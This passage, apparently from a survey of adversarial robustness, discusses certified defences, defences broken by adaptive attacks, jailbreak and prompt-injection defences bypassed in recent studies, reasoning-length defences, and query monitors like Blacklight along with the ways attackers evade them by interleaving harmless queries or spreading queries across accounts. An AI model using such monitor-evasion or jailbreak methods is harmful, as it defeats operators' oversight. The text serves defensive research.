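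In practice the operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the operator has to run the classifier on about 690 noisy copies of one image and get the same label every time. More noise can give a larger radius but also hides detail that the classifier needs. The guarantee is only that the label will not change, and the label may still be wrong.

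A radius of 1.16 is small because it covers the whole image. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 5 brightness levels in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than one level in each of the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture. Turning a single pixel from black to white already exceeds the radius, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A sticker that does this to 100 pixels produces a distance of about 17.

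For a program file, the numerical distance between byte values has little meaning, because the values are only codes. Researchers have adapted smoothing to measure distance by the number of edited bytes instead, but the attacks on malware detectors described earlier often added hundreds of kilobytes. The monotonic classifiers tried on malware suit that threat better, because they don't assume a limit on how much an attacker adds.

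Prompts have the same problem. A paraphrase can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. A certificate based on the number of changed words would cover the added "not" but miss the paraphrase.

Methods other than smoothing can also prove robustness, but provably robust networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network whose designers proved that it classifies 32.24% of test images correctly under any permitted change. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 32.64%, so the proven figure is within 0.4 percentage points of the true one. The network classified just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

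### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

A defence without a proof needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, and most early defences were not tested with a good one. In 2018 Anish Athalye, who had led the work on the 3D-printed turtle, worked with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to examine nine newly accepted defences. Seven of them relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but left the examples in place, much as the flat scores of Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors had at first hidden the detectors' weakness. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

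Their methods were fairly simple. If a defence rounds pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the rounded values stay constant under small changes and then jump. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the model but treat it as a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye's group had averaged over views of the turtle.

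Croce and colleagues try to keep such defences out of RobustBench. They generally accept only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation for each input. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Three entries, each of which added a component to an existing adversarially trained model, show why that is necessary.

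| Added component | Robust accuracy of the original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component seemed to help under the standard test, but all three models did slightly worse than the models they were built on under adaptive attacks, which take the added component into account. The successful attack on the Neural ODE block included adversarial examples transferred from the original model. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and so names the first of the three as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, although it ranks second when the adaptive result is included.

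Any reported robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. Researchers who know this still overestimate their own defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences, most of which their designers had already tested with some form of adaptive attack.

The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and bypassed most of them over 90% of the time. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

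### Extra reasoning time

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Operators can let them reason for longer, which could work as a general defence because it does not depend on having seen the attack before.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models more robust to attack. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. The gains were smaller for requests where the rules were ambiguous, because longer reasoning cannot resolve ambiguity in the policy. The researchers also found that an attacker could target the reasoning itself, by getting the model to cut it short or waste it on something unproductive.

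*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When it was visible, longer reasoning made the models less safe, because harmful material could appear in an intermediate step even if the final answer was a refusal. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk, except for an agent that calls other software while it reasons, because an intermediate step can then do harm directly.

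Both papers used models that are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that these rates depend on what the attacker can see is likely to hold for longer. Extra reasoning also costs money on every request, including harmless ones.

### The model as one part of a system

Kevin Eykholt, who had led the stop-sign experiment, argued with Ahmed and other colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the usual threat model makes the attacker's job too easy. It assumes that the attacker can query a model without limit and that nobody is watching, so a defence has to be nearly perfect and built into the model. In a deployed system, the attacker also has to get access, learn how the model behaves and avoid notice, and the operator can interfere at each stage.

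Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one improper request among others chosen to look normal. To plan this, the attacker needs to know the model's internals and, in the weaker version of the attack, 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would witness about 140 requests that week. This assumes one request per patient, but even ten per patient would give only 1,400. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could also bypass the detector altogether.

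They also describe a real crime in which such stages mattered. In 2018, two fraudsters in China animated photographs of other people's faces and fed them to a facial recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The system apparently allowed unlimited attempts, so a limit on failures or a check on the camera might have stopped them regardless of the model's robust accuracy.

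**Hiding scores and limiting queries.** An operator can return only a label, or nothing, and can cap the number of requests. Hiding scores alone did little to protect the malware detectors that Demetrio and colleagues attacked. Query limits help more when each attempt takes the attacker money or effort. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiments, a black-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model took about 72 queries on average. A cap of 20 queries per account would stop an attacker with one account, but four accounts would allow enough queries for an average attack.

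**Monitoring queries.** Attacks of this kind submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues added Blacklight, a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm when two are too similar. Without it, both a white-box and a black-box attack eventually succeeded on all 100 test images. With it, the white-box attack succeeded before detection on 41 images against an ordinary model and 7 against an adversarially trained one, while the black-box attack did so on 24 and 13. The two defences worked better together because adversarial training made the attacks take longer, giving the monitor more to detect.

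The white-box figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker with a copy of the model can run the attack privately and submit only the finished image. The 100% attack success rate without a monitor is also surprising, because the adversarially trained model kept 51.59% accuracy in a standard white-box test. The simulation probably allowed perturbations larger than the usual limit.

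The researchers then let the attacker adapt by placing harmless images between attempts. With 35 images in each gap, the attacks still succeeded at most a quarter of the time. Longer gaps pushed earlier attempts out of the monitor's memory, and almost all the attacks succeeded. A white-box attack that needs seven rounds would then require about 300 harmless images, which would only delay the attacker.

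An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. The operator can then compare queries across all users, and Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they did this with more than 130,000 test images and voice recordings. But those collections contain distinct items. A malware scanner receives the same file from thousands of customers, so it would need some other sign of an attack.

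**Combining detectors.** Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but adversarial examples transfer between models, so the real figure is higher. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs could also flag almost 3% together, unless the operator arranges them in a cascade. Detectors built specifically to recognise adversarial examples have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017.

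**Monitoring accounts and retraining.** An operator who traces suspicious requests to an account can suspend it, investigate what else it did and train the classifier on the new attack. A detected attack then works only until the operator responds. This defence depends on detection, and the retrained model may have new weaknesses.

An attacker can study these layers as well as the model. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite two examples. Feng and colleagues (2023) designed attacks against monitors such as Blacklight and concluded that the monitors were "not yet secure against black-box attacks". Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) redesigned existing attacks to make fewer queries that a security system would flag, reducing the number to a few hundred. Eykholt and colleagues answer that a few hundred flagged queries are still plenty to alert a defender, and that a layer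 is useful if it slows the attacker, even if it eventually fails.

Which side is right depends largely on where the model runs. A chatbot's operator sees every request and can close an account, so extra layers can make an attack slow and difficult. An attacker who buys antivirus software or a car can test it in private for months, and the maker sees nothing until the finished attack appears. Even for a chatbot, layers that detect repeated attempts do little against someone who copies a published jailbreak.
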